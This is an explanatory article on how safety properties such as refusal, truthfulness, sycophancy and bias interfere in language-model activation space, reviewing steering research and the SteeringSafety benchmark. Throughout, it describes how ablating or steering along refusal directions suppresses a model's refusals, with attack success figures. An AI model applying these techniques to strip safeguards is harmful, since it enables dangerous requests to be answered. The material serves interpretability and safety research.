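# Interference between safety-relevant directions in activation space

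## What a direction is, and how two directions can interfere

A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and predicts the next piece of text from the result. Many properties of the text, and of the model's behaviour, vary along straight lines in the space of these numbers. For example, requests run from harmless to harmful along one line, and answers become more flattering or less truthful along others. Researchers call such a line a direction. They can often change the model's behaviour without retraining it by pushing the numbers along a direction while the model runs, which is called steering.

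Developers want a model to refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth, avoid flattery, treat social groups fairly and not make things up. A push meant to change one of these properties often changes another, which is called interference. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such side effects, calls it entanglement. If each property had its own direction, and a push along one didn't change the others, developers could adjust each property separately. Modular alignment is the hope that something like this is possible, with a separate component for each safety property.

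### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, at each layer, it computes a list of d numbers called an activation. The model's design fixes d, which is usually in the thousands. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,536 for a small Qwen2.5 model and 5,120 for one about nine times its size. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, and lengths and angles work as they do in ordinary geometry.

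Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds something to a running activation, the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update in two steps. With some technical details left out, they are:

h̃ = h + Attention(h and the activations of earlier tokens)

h_next = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

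Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. Both add their output to the stream, so whatever a researcher adds at one layer stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This is why steering works. But attention and the MLP are nonlinear, so doubling their input does not simply double their output. This makes it hard to predict how an added vector will affect later layers from the vector alone.

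### Finding a direction

The most common recipe is the difference in means. Collect examples with the property and examples without it, run the model on both sets, and subtract:

v = (average h with the property) − (average h without it)

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction, which partly controls whether a chat model refuses, by subtracting the model's average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average activation on 128 harmful ones.

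The recipe takes little compute, but the vector includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the harmful requests are also longer, the vector includes length too. This matters for interference because two vectors can then overlap merely because both pairs of example sets happened to differ in, say, politeness. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) limits the problem by using pairs of prompts that are identical except for the letter of the chosen answer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the recipe also misses any property that changes how activations spread without changing their average.

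To check that a direction tracks its property, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that scores each activation:

score = w·h + b

Here w·h is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), and b is a constant. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference in means itself as w instead of training a separate classifier.

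A high AUROC shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues note that linear probes can read many properties of the input even from untrained networks with random weights. They grade claims about a feature on six levels, and a successful probe ranks near the bottom. Claims about what a feature does in the model need evidence from an intervention.

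### Changing the activations

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the vector:

h' = h + m v

A positive m strengthens the property and a negative m weakens it. If m is too large in magnitude, the output turns into gibberish. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) first looks for the widest range of strengths at which the text stays coherent, and measures side effects only within that range.

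Directional ablation removes a direction instead. For a direction r of length 1, the dot product h·r says how far the activation reaches along r, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h' = h − (h·r) r

If h·r is 7, ablation subtracts 7r and leaves nothing along r. Arditi and colleagues add a vector at only one layer, but they ablate at every layer and every token. Ablating at every layer prevents later layers from restoring the direction, which they could do after an edit at a single layer.

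For refusal, the usual measure of the result is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests made

A person or program has to decide which outputs count as answers. Arditi and colleagues search the output for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and separately use a classifier to judge whether the content is harmful. Li and colleagues use a language model to sort each output into safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible. The last category is useful because gibberish contains no refusal phrase but doesn't help an attacker either. Rates from different judges are only roughly comparable. They are also imprecise because both papers use JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests, so the sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points for rates near 50%.

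### How much overlap to expect by chance

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two directions coincide:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). People used to correlations may read a cosine of 0.1 as nothing much. In a space of thousands of dimensions that is a mistake, because two random directions there are almost always very close to a right angle.

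The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction, taken at length 1. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so the square of the first coordinate averages 1/d. For d = 4,096, a typical cosine is therefore about 1/64, or roughly 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six times as large, and two random directions would reach it less than once in a billion tries.

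This baseline assumes that every direction is equally likely, but real activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. If most of the variation fell within 100 dimensions, a typical chance cosine would be 1/√100, or 0.1. Some researchers therefore rescale the space by the covariance of the activations before taking the cosine. The cosine also depends on the layer. In *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering several attributes at once, the cosine between the same two vectors goes from near zero at some layers to strongly negative at others. Steering at a different layer changes the pattern of interference but does not eliminate it.

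### A worked example

Suppose that a sycophancy vector v, which makes a model agree with and flatter the user, has length 10 and a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal direction r, which has length 1. Then

v·r = 10 × (−0.3) = −3

so adding v once lowers the refusal component h·r by 3. (Length matters as much as angle. A vector of length 60 with a cosine of only −0.05 would do the same.) Suppose also that the model refuses whenever this component is above 5 by the last layer. A blatantly harmful request with a component of 12 drops to 9, and the model still refuses it. A borderline request with a component of 7 drops to 4, and the model answers.

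The obvious repair is to take the overlap out of the vector before adding it:

v⊥ = v − (v·r) r = v + 3r

Now v⊥·r = −3 + 3 = 0. The new vector has length √(100 − 9), about 9.5, so it keeps most of the original push. At the layer where the researcher adds it, the refusal components stay at 12 and 7.

Later layers can still lower the refusal component. Suppose a unit in a later MLP reads the activation's component along v⊥, outputs zero when that component is 6 or less, and outputs the excess when it is larger. Without steering the component is 2, so the output is zero. With steering it is about 11.5, so the output is 5.5. If the unit's weights add −0.5 times that output along r, the refusal component falls by about 2.8. The borderline request ends at 4.2, and the model answers it again, even though v⊥ has no overlap with r. The original v would have activated the unit just as strongly, and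 the refusal component would have fallen by 5.8 in total, so replacing v with v⊥ prevented only about half of the fall.

The numbers are invented, but there is evidence for the mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a second refusal direction at right angles to the usual one. They then ablated one of the two and tracked the other through the layers on 128 harmful instructions. In the later layers the other direction weakened too, whichever one they ablated. Li and colleagues removed the refusal overlap from their steering vectors, as in the calculation above, and most of the effect on attack success remained. They suggest that later layers may rebuild the refusal component, or that refusal occupies more than one direction and they removed only one. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

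### Three things called interference

Papers on this subject use "interference" and its synonyms for at least three different findings.

- **Overlap** is a fact about geometry: two directions at a given layer have a cosine clearly different from zero. A researcher can compute it from the vectors alone.
- **A side effect of steering** is a fact about behaviour: pushing the activations along the direction for one property changes how the model scores on another. Ong and colleagues, for instance, steer a model at five strengths, have a second model rate the outputs on 67 behaviours, and take the slope of each rating against the strength.
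- **A side effect of training** is a difference between two sets of weights: after fine-tuning for one property, the model behaves differently on another. Siu and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can make a model less fair and less safe, and that training on human approval can make it more sycophantic and less truthful.

These are three separate phenomena, as the invented model above shows. For the blatant request, at 12, overlap lowered the component by 3, but the model still refused, so there was no side effect in behaviour. Steering with the repaired vector had a side effect even though there was no overlap.

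Now suppose a developer instead fine-tunes the same model on friendly conversations in which it no longer flatters. None of them contains a harmful request, so the data doesn't reinforce refusal, and the threshold for refusing rises from 5 to 8. The model now answers the borderline request, whose refusal component is 7, even though the angle between v and r may not have changed. Steering against sycophancy by subtracting v would have had the opposite effect, because it raises the refusal component by 3 and so makes refusal more likely. The developer could also have kept the threshold at 5 by mixing refusals into the training data. Training would then have had no side effect on refusal, while steering would.

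Real models show similar gaps between geometry and behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares steering directions from several sources, including descriptions of risk attitudes and profiles of the "Big Five" personality traits. These two families of directions overlap, but when the researchers removed the other families one at a time, the two kept on average 72% and 76% of their effects on how the model describes itself. Most of each effect therefore did not depend on any single other family, though the paper notes that it could still depend on several together.

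Ong and colleagues give another argument against inferring side effects from the cosine. The cosine is symmetric, since the overlap of A with B equals the overlap of B with A, but side effects can depend on which direction is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Across their three models, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs with a significant effect both ways, and no symmetric measure can predict both signs correctly. In their data the plain cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Li and colleagues still find that the cosine with the refusal direction predicts changes in attack success well in most of their models, though Ong and colleagues find no such relation for refusal in theirs.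 An overlap on its own is therefore a reason to run a behavioural test, but the test is also worth running when there is no overlap.

### Superposition, the usual explanation

Researchers usually explain the overlap between directions for different properties by superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Only d directions can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

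In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in very small networks trained on artificial data. One network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five in a regular pentagon, where neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.31.

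The price is cross-talk. If feature i has strength f_i and a direction w_i of length 1, and the activation is the sum of all the features, then reading along w_i gives

w_i·h = f_i + Σ (w_i·w_j) f_j

with the sum running over all the other features j. Every active feature leaks into the reading in proportion to its cosine. The arrangement pays off when features are rare, because few are then active together, and because a nonlinear step can filter out small leaks. Steering sits badly with both conditions. It adds a large amount of one feature whether or not the text calls for it, and a leak that the network normally filters out could then be big enough to get through.

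It is uncertain how far this carries over to real language models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Shi and colleagues described an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) on the Pythia language models. Single neurons responded to many unrelated word combinations, while a sum of three neurons picked out one compound word almost perfectly. Superposition would predict this, but the experiment did not test whether the model holds more readable features than it has dimensions.

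There is also a question of size. Shi and colleagues give a classical lower bound, the Welch bound, on the largest overlap among n directions in d dimensions:

largest |cosine| ≥ √((n − d) ÷ (d(n − 1)))

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this comes to about 0.016, the same as the chance level for two random directions. Crowding on that scale makes some overlap unavoidable, but a cosine near −0.3 needs a further cause. One possible cause comes from the toy models, where features that rarely occur together can share a line in opposite directions with little added error. Sycophancy and refusal might be such a pair, since a model that is refusing a user seldom flatters them. Another possible cause, mentioned earlier, is that the example sets differ in something irrelevant.

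If superposition is right, the directions that researchers extract by hand may be mixtures of finer features. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find those finer features without naming them in advance. It is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

z = σ(U h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

The first line turns the activation h into a long list of strengths z, where σ is a simple nonlinear function that sets most of them to zero. The second rebuilds the activation as ĥ, using the columns of D as feature directions. U and D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. Training makes |h − ĥ|² small while penalising or limiting the number of active features.

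The dictionary entries may not be the model's own features. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B in which a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word activated instead. In a steering benchmark of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues (2025), which the survey also covers, the simpler method, difference in means, scored 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2, while sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165. Prompting the model scored 0.894. Later work with better-chosen features has narrowed the gap between sparse autoencoders and the supervised methods.

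### What modular alignment would have to show

We can now test the claim of modular alignment with experiments. Given two properties, A and B, A would have to pass three tests to have a component of its own.

**Separate reading** means that a probe for A works whether or not B is present. If a sycophancy probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on a mixed set of examples, but the sycophantic answers in that set are also the false ones, the probe may be tracking falsehood. The test needs examples where only one of the two properties is present, such as a correct answer with flattery, and the AUROC has to stay high on those examples.

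Two directions, A and B, allow **separate steering** if moving A by a useful amount leaves B's measured behaviour about where it was. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this test is needed because two features can lie in different directions without the model using them independently. The test has to run both ways, because moving A can affect B differently from how moving B affects A. Wollschläger and colleagues propose a related condition, representational independence, under which ablating either direction leaves the other as strong as before in the activations at every layer. This is stricter than requiring the directions to be at right angles at one layer, but it concerns only the activations, so behaviour still has to be measured separately.

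**Separate training** requires that fine-tuning for A does not change behaviour related to B, and that the old probe and steering vector for B still work on the new weights. This may be the most important test in practice, because developers mostly change models by training them. A steering result cannot replace it, as the friendly conversations in the invented example showed.

None of the tests has a natural threshold for passing. An experiment that finds no side effect rules out only those large enough for it to detect. In the measurements of Ong and colleagues, the smallest detectable side effect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on a four-point scale, and the median detected side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. How large a side effect must be to matter depends on the property. A slight loss of politeness is a nuisance, but an equally small drop in refusal could mean that the model answers a few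 more dangerous requests in every hundred.

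## A benchmark of side effects across nine safety properties

To find out whether properties can move separately, researchers have to push one and measure the others. Early papers on suppressing refusal usually measured only reasoning and truthfulness, which Siu and colleagues later found to change fairly little. After each push, their benchmark, *SteeringSafety*, tests the model on 18 datasets that cover nine properties. The main experiments use three open chat models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which are small by current standards.

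### What the benchmark steers and measures

Siu and colleagues steer five of the nine properties:

- **Refusal**, which they suppress, so that the model answers harmful requests.
- **Intrinsic hallucination**, which they reduce. The model gets a text and a question, and hallucinates if it contradicts the text or invents an answer that the text doesn't contain.
- **Extrinsic hallucination**, which they also reduce. Here the model answers factual questions from memory.
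- **Implicit bias**, meaning stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions about people.
- **Explicit bias**, meaning agreement with toxic statements about social groups. They try to reduce both kinds of bias.

They only measure the other four. Social behaviours include sycophancy, posing as a human, favouring the developer's own products and trying to prolong the conversation. Reasoning covers science questions and long documents. Epistemic integrity covers common misconceptions and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a user's text while rephrasing it. Normative judgment covers short moral dilemmas and political opinions.

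The researchers did not steer models to refuse more. Adding the refusal vector makes a model refuse harmless requests as well, so its scores on the other datasets would mean little. The unsteered models also answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, which left almost no room for improvement. These are fair reasons, but the refusal experiments therefore only show what happens when an attacker removes a safeguard. A developer who strengthens it might see different side effects. The experiments on hallucination and bias are closer to what a developer would do.

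The benchmark compares five steering methods. DIM takes the difference in means and ablates that direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. ACE also uses the difference in means, but it edits only one layer and sets the component along the direction to a baseline level instead of zero. CAA computes the difference in means from two-option questions and adds the resulting vector. PCA finds the line along which the activations vary most, and LAT does the same for differences between randomly paired activations. Both then add a vector along the line they find.

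For each model, method and target, the researchers search for the layer and strength that work best on a validation set, which favors the methods. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that earlier benchmarks do not test whether a single fixed configuration stays reliable.

### Effectiveness and entanglement

Two scores summarise each experiment. If y is a model's score on a dataset before steering, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

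effectiveness = average over the target's datasets of (y_steered − y) ÷ (1 − y)

entanglement = √(average over the other datasets of (y_steered − y)²)

For refusal, y is the attack success rate, so high effectiveness means a successful jailbreak.

Suppose a developer steers against implicit bias, and the share of unbiased answers rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The effectiveness is 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 0.5, because steering has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. A rise from 0.40 to 0.50 would count for only 0.17. Suppose also that four other scores change: avoiding sycophancy by −0.12, morality by −0.04, reasoning by 0 and truthfulness by +0.03. Then

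entanglement = √((0.0144 + 0.0016 + 0 + 0.0009) ÷ 4) = √0.004225 = 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. Squaring lets the largest change dominate, and here the change in sycophancy alone would give 6 points. Squaring also discards the sign, so the gain in truthfulness counts as entanglement just as a loss would. To recover the sign, Siu and colleagues split the squared total into a harmful and a beneficial part. In the example, harmful changes make up about 95% of it.

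The benchmark measures effectiveness relative to the room for improvement, but it measures entanglement in raw changes. The researchers chose raw changes for entanglement because dividing by the baseline or by the remaining room could make a tiny change look very large on a dataset where the model was already nearly perfect.

### How much of the drift is noise

Because entanglement squares the changes, random ups and downs add to it instead of cancelling out. It therefore has a noise floor above zero.

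The benchmark has 110 test prompts for sycophancy. Suppose steering changes the verdict on 11 of them, and each change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse. The expected net change is zero, but the typical net change is √11, or 3.3 prompts, which is 3 percentage points. On the 750 moral dilemmas, the same 10% rate of random changes would give a typical net change of only 1.2 points. All four social behaviours have about 110 prompts, so they would show more entanglement than morality even if steering had no systematic effect on any of them.

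GPT-4o judges whether each answer shows one of the social behaviours, which also adds some noise. Its agreement with human annotators is 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent figure for refusal is 0.92. Siu and colleagues advise reading the results on social behaviours as "indicative trends rather than precise measurements".

They test each change for statistical significance and correct for the large number of tests, but they don't give a noise floor. A significant result is unlikely to come from luck with the prompts. It doesn't show that the chosen direction matters, though, because steering by the same amount in any direction might have had the same effect. The natural control is to steer along random directions, which they don't report doing.

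Ong and colleagues did run a random-direction control in their own study. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 on the four-point scale, roughly a thirtieth of the median significant side effect. Even with this control, they found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in *SteeringSafety*, which makes it less likely that the side effects in *SteeringSafety* come from disturbance alone. But they used different prompts and steering strengths, and they added vectors, whereas DIM and ACE remove or reset a component.

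The signs of the changes provide another partial check. Of the 990 changes that Siu and colleagues classify, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes were only moderately more common than beneficial ones, but they make up 84.3% of the total squared size, so the large changes are mostly harmful. Noise centred on zero would not produce this pattern, but a random direction might, because disturbing a model that works well is more likely to damage it than to improve it.

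### Where the side effects fall

The table gives the entanglement in percentage points across the three models and five methods, with the harmful share in brackets. It leaves out political opinions, where neither direction counts as harmful.

| Property affected | Refusal suppressed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
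| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Normative judgment | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

Suppressing refusal disturbed social behaviours most, almost always for the worse. The largest drop on a social behaviour across the benchmark was 76 points. Suppressing refusal also lowered the commonsense morality score by up to 26 points, but most of the change it caused in epistemic integrity was an improvement. Reasoning scores changed by about 1 point whatever the researchers steered, so a developer who checked only reasoning would conclude that steering has almost no side effects.

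The noise estimated above matters more for the smaller numbers. If random changes contribute 3 points to social behaviours, removing them (by subtracting squares) lowers the 12.9 for refusal steering only to about 12.5, but lowers the 3.7 for bias steering to about 2. The effect of refusal steering is therefore clearly real, but a good part of the effect of bias steering could be noise.

The 12.9 figure probably understates the side effects of a successful jailbreak. In the default setting, only DIM and ACE suppressed refusal. The other three methods reached attack success rates of 1% to 7% on the validation prompts, hardly more than the unsteered models. DIM was also excluded for Gemma because none of its directions passed a filter described below. So only five of the 14 combinations of model and method worked. If the other nine had no side effects, the typical change in social behaviours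 among the five would be above 20 points.

The same problem makes it hard to compare the columns. Steering against extrinsic hallucination worked poorly, and even the steered models answered only 9% to 15% of the validation questions correctly. Steering that barely changes its target behavior is unlikely to change other behaviors much, so the 0.8-point change in refusal is weak evidence that hallucination and refusal are independent. The 6.9-point change in normative judgment is stronger evidence of interference, because it occurred even though the steering often had little effect on hallucination.

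Answer format may explain part of the pattern. For social behaviours, the model writes up to 64 tokens of free text, which leaves room for small changes in tone. Suppressing refusal might also remove stock phrases such as "as an AI", which would make the model seem more human to the judge. For half of the datasets, including all the reasoning ones, the model only picks an option. But format can't explain the whole pattern, because results on the moral dilemmas, which are also multiple-choice, changed a great deal.

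Steering against hallucination moved political opinions by up to 25 points to the right or 28 points to the left, depending on the model. (The abstract on the conference's page for the paper gives a narrower range, from 21 points to the right to 19 to the left.) These shifts need some caution because the test asks the model to pick a left-leaning or a right-leaning opinion, and the steered models often did neither. The Llama models gave no valid answer to two thirds of the questions, and Gemma gave none to about one third. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options. A shift in these probabilities is a real change inside the model, but a user who asked the question would often have seen neither answer.

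On long documents the largest change was 6.1 points, and Siu and colleagues suggest that the directions may not apply as well to such inputs. A simpler possible explanation for Llama is that its score had almost no room to fall, since it was 26% before steering and guessing on the four-option questions gets 25%.

### One target, different side effects

In the benchmark, two methods with the same target often have different side effects, which suggests that overlap between properties isn't the only cause. Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness by entanglement to get the improvement per unit of side effect. For refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, ACE scores 9.68 and DIM scores 4.62, but for bias in the same model, ACE scores 2.15 and DIM scores 6.88. Both methods start from a difference in means, so much of the contrast must come from which layer supplied the direction and how the method applied it.

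Larger models did not reliably give a better trade-off. For refusal, DIM's ratio was 4.69 in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 7.63 at 3 billion and 4.62 at 7 billion. In the smallest of these models, DIM's ratio for bias was negative, so steering against bias made the model more biased.

Steering that improved answers on implicit bias could also worsen answers on explicit bias. Developers would probably expect a single fairness component to control both.

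In an additional experiment, steering towards better answers on the moral dilemmas improved Llama's score by up to 21.2 points, Gemma's moderately and Qwen's hardly at all. With ACE and CAA, Llama also hallucinated less about the texts it was given, but it hallucinated more from memory and showed more of both kinds of bias. The increase in bias is surprising if morality and fairness are related. A direction extracted from moral dilemmas may capture something narrower than morality, such as how the model answers short questions about right and wrong.

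Siu and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and mention superposition only as a hypothesis about what causes the side effects. The benchmark doesn't test this hypothesis, because none of its scores measures which features a direction contains. In an earlier version of the paper, they guessed that the side effects come from shared mechanisms for interpreting prompts as well as from overlap between concepts.

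In a summary for a general audience, Siu and colleagues say that the side effects follow "no clear pattern". Ong and colleagues found that a single trade-off, roughly between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects they measured, although about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after they removed it. The two findings are compatible because Ong and colleagues rated free text, where a longer answer can raise many ratings at once. Such a shift would not show up in answers to multiple-choice questions.

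### Limiting the push

The default setting in *SteeringSafety* includes a limit on how much steering may change the model's answers to ordinary requests. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ p ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability of a possible next token without steering, q is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over all tokens. If steering changes nothing, the KL divergence is 0. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Steering that changes them to 75% and 25% gives a KL divergence of about 0.07, while steering that changes them to 70% and 30% gives about 0.12. The researchers average the KL divergence over harmless instructions and discard any combination of layer and steering strength for which the average exceeds 0.1.

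How much the filter limits steering depends on the model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it made no difference to which refusal settings were selected. In Llama, removing it raised the attack success rate on validation prompts from 1% to 58% for LAT and from 7% to 52% for PCA. In Gemma, every DIM direction for refusal failed the filter, and without it DIM reached 72%. The filter also limited useful steering. Without it, LAT's validation score on intrinsic hallucination in Llama rose from 0.43 to 0.65. In the earlier version of the paper, which covered Qwen and Llama, Siu and colleagues found that removing the filter often improved effectiveness slightly and increased entanglement.

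The filter is a crude protection because it checks only the first token of the answer, and only on ordinary instructions. An intervention can pass it and still make the model more flattering later in the answer, or change its judgment on a moral dilemma.

Conditional steering limits the push in another way, by applying it only to prompts that resemble the target. Before steering, the method compares the activation h with a condition vector c:

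steer only if cos(h, c) > threshold

For some targets, the gate allows steering only below the threshold instead of above it. In the benchmark, this gate replaces the KL filter, so the steering can be stronger. For refusal in Qwen and Llama, the gates for DIM and ACE reached an F1 score of 0.997, where 1 means that a gate opens on every target prompt and on no other. The earlier version of the paper reports that conditional steering produced most of the best trade-offs, often reducing entanglement considerably with only a small loss of effectiveness. Refusal in Qwen was one of the clear successes.

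For bias, the gate failed to contain the side effects, even though most of the gates for implicit bias in Qwen and Llama recognized the target prompts well, with F1 scores above 0.9. This is probably because the researchers chose each gate to separate the target prompts from ordinary open-ended instructions. The bias prompts are multiple-choice or agree-or-disagree questions, as are many of the prompts for morality, politics and reasoning. A gate can distinguish bias questions from open-ended instructions by format alone, and it will then also open for a moral dilemma in the same format. Harmful requests are easier to isolate because they differ from the other prompts in content.

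Even a perfect gate would not disentangle the directions, because it only controls when the model is steered. The benchmark measures side effects on prompts for other properties, where a good gate does not steer the model. It does not detect when a steered model flatters the user while answering a harmful request. A gate therefore helps when two properties matter on different prompts, such as questions about weapons and requests for product recommendations. It helps much less when one prompt involves both, as when a user asks the model to approve a dangerous plan.

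## Whether refusal is one direction or several

*SteeringSafety* treats refusal as one target, and the two methods that suppressed it in the benchmark's default setting both edit a single direction. If refusal has only one direction, a developer can check every other property for overlap with it, but if there are several, removing the overlap with one leaves the others open to interference. Li and colleagues gave this as one of the explanations for why their repair mostly failed. Refusal is probably the safety property whose internal representation researchers have studied most closely, so it is a good case for testing whether a single named property has a single component.

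### The case for a single direction

Arditi and colleagues argued that refusal is one direction, based on 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference in means at every layer and at each formatting token after the user's request. They then kept the one vector that best met three criteria: ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and the model otherwise changed little.

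Ablating the direction tests whether refusal needs it, and the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests after ablation. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, the vector was added on harmless requests, and the models refused those too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Neither test shows that there is only one such direction, because the search kept only the best vector for each model. Arditi and colleagues call the paper "more of an existence proof". Their results for Llama-2 7B also give reason for caution. The ablated model answered 80% of a set of harmful requests, but only 23% when its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, came first. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

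They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something like "harm" or "danger". *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes later work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a separate refusal direction at the formatting tokens after it. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

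Ablation consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, while scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error. Among the largest models of each family, the TruthfulQA drop ranged from 1.0 points in Llama-2 70B to 3.5 points in Yi 34B. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA has questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

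### How much of the side effect comes from the recipe

The drop could mean that refusal and truthfulness share something in the model. It could also mean that the difference in means picked up something besides refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues provide evidence on this because they found their directions in another way. They started from a random vector and improved it by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each lower a penalty. The penalty has three parts:

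- With the direction ablated, the model fails to answer a harmful request.
- With the direction added, the model fails to refuse a harmless request.
- Ablating the direction changes the model's answers to harmless requests, as measured by the KL divergence.

The third part penalises side effects directly, which a difference in means cannot do. Across seven models, ablating the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, while ablating the optimised direction lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4 points. The drop was 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference in means but only to 56.7 with the optimised direction.

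So a good part of what looked like interference between refusal and truthfulness came from a poorly aimed vector. Some damage remained in all seven models. It may not be unavoidable, though, because the penalty covered ordinary instructions and not questions like those in TruthfulQA. (Edits in the other direction, which make a model more truthful, can weaken refusal too.)

### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They looked for N directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another, such that every mixture of them with non-negative weights also works:

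r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

They call such a region a concept cone. In two dimensions it is a quarter of the plane, and in three it is shaped like the corner of a room. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it, ablated each one and measured the attack success rate. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As the dimension grew, however, the least effective directions in the cone became much weaker, especially in small models.

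A model can have a cone even if it has only one mechanism for refusal. Suppose, for example, that a model's activations have components a, b and c along three perpendicular directions, and that the model refuses whenever a + b + c is above 7. A harmful request has components 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 9, and a harmless request has 0, 0 and 0.

Ablating the first direction removes 3 from the total for the harmful request, which leaves 6, so the model answers. Adding 8 along the first direction brings the total for the harmless request to 8, so the model refuses. The other two directions work equally well, and so does every mixture in the cone. For a mixture of length 1 with weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃,

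ablation lowers the harmful total by 3(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)²

adding 8r raises the harmless total by 8(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)

When no weight is negative, the weights sum to at least 1, so ablation removes at least 3 and addition contributes at least 8. When some weights are negative, the effects can cancel. For example, the weights of the direction (b₁ − b₂)/√2 sum to zero, so it changes neither total.

This model has a three-dimensional refusal cone, but whether it refuses depends on a single number. A cone with several dimensions is therefore not enough to show that there are several mechanisms, so Wollschläger and colleagues needed a stricter test.

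### Representational independence

In the invented model, the difference in means is (3, 3, 3). Any direction at right angles to it has weights that sum to zero, so it has no influence on refusal. In real models, however, Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction at right angles to the difference in means that still controlled refusal. But ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, so both could still act through the same mechanism.

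Representational independence rules this out. Two directions a and b are independent if, at every layer,

cos(h, a) = cos(h with b ablated, a)

cos(h, b) = cos(h with a ablated, b)

Here "h with b ablated" is the activation in a run where b is removed from the first layer onwards. If removing b causes a later layer to write less of a, the first equation fails.

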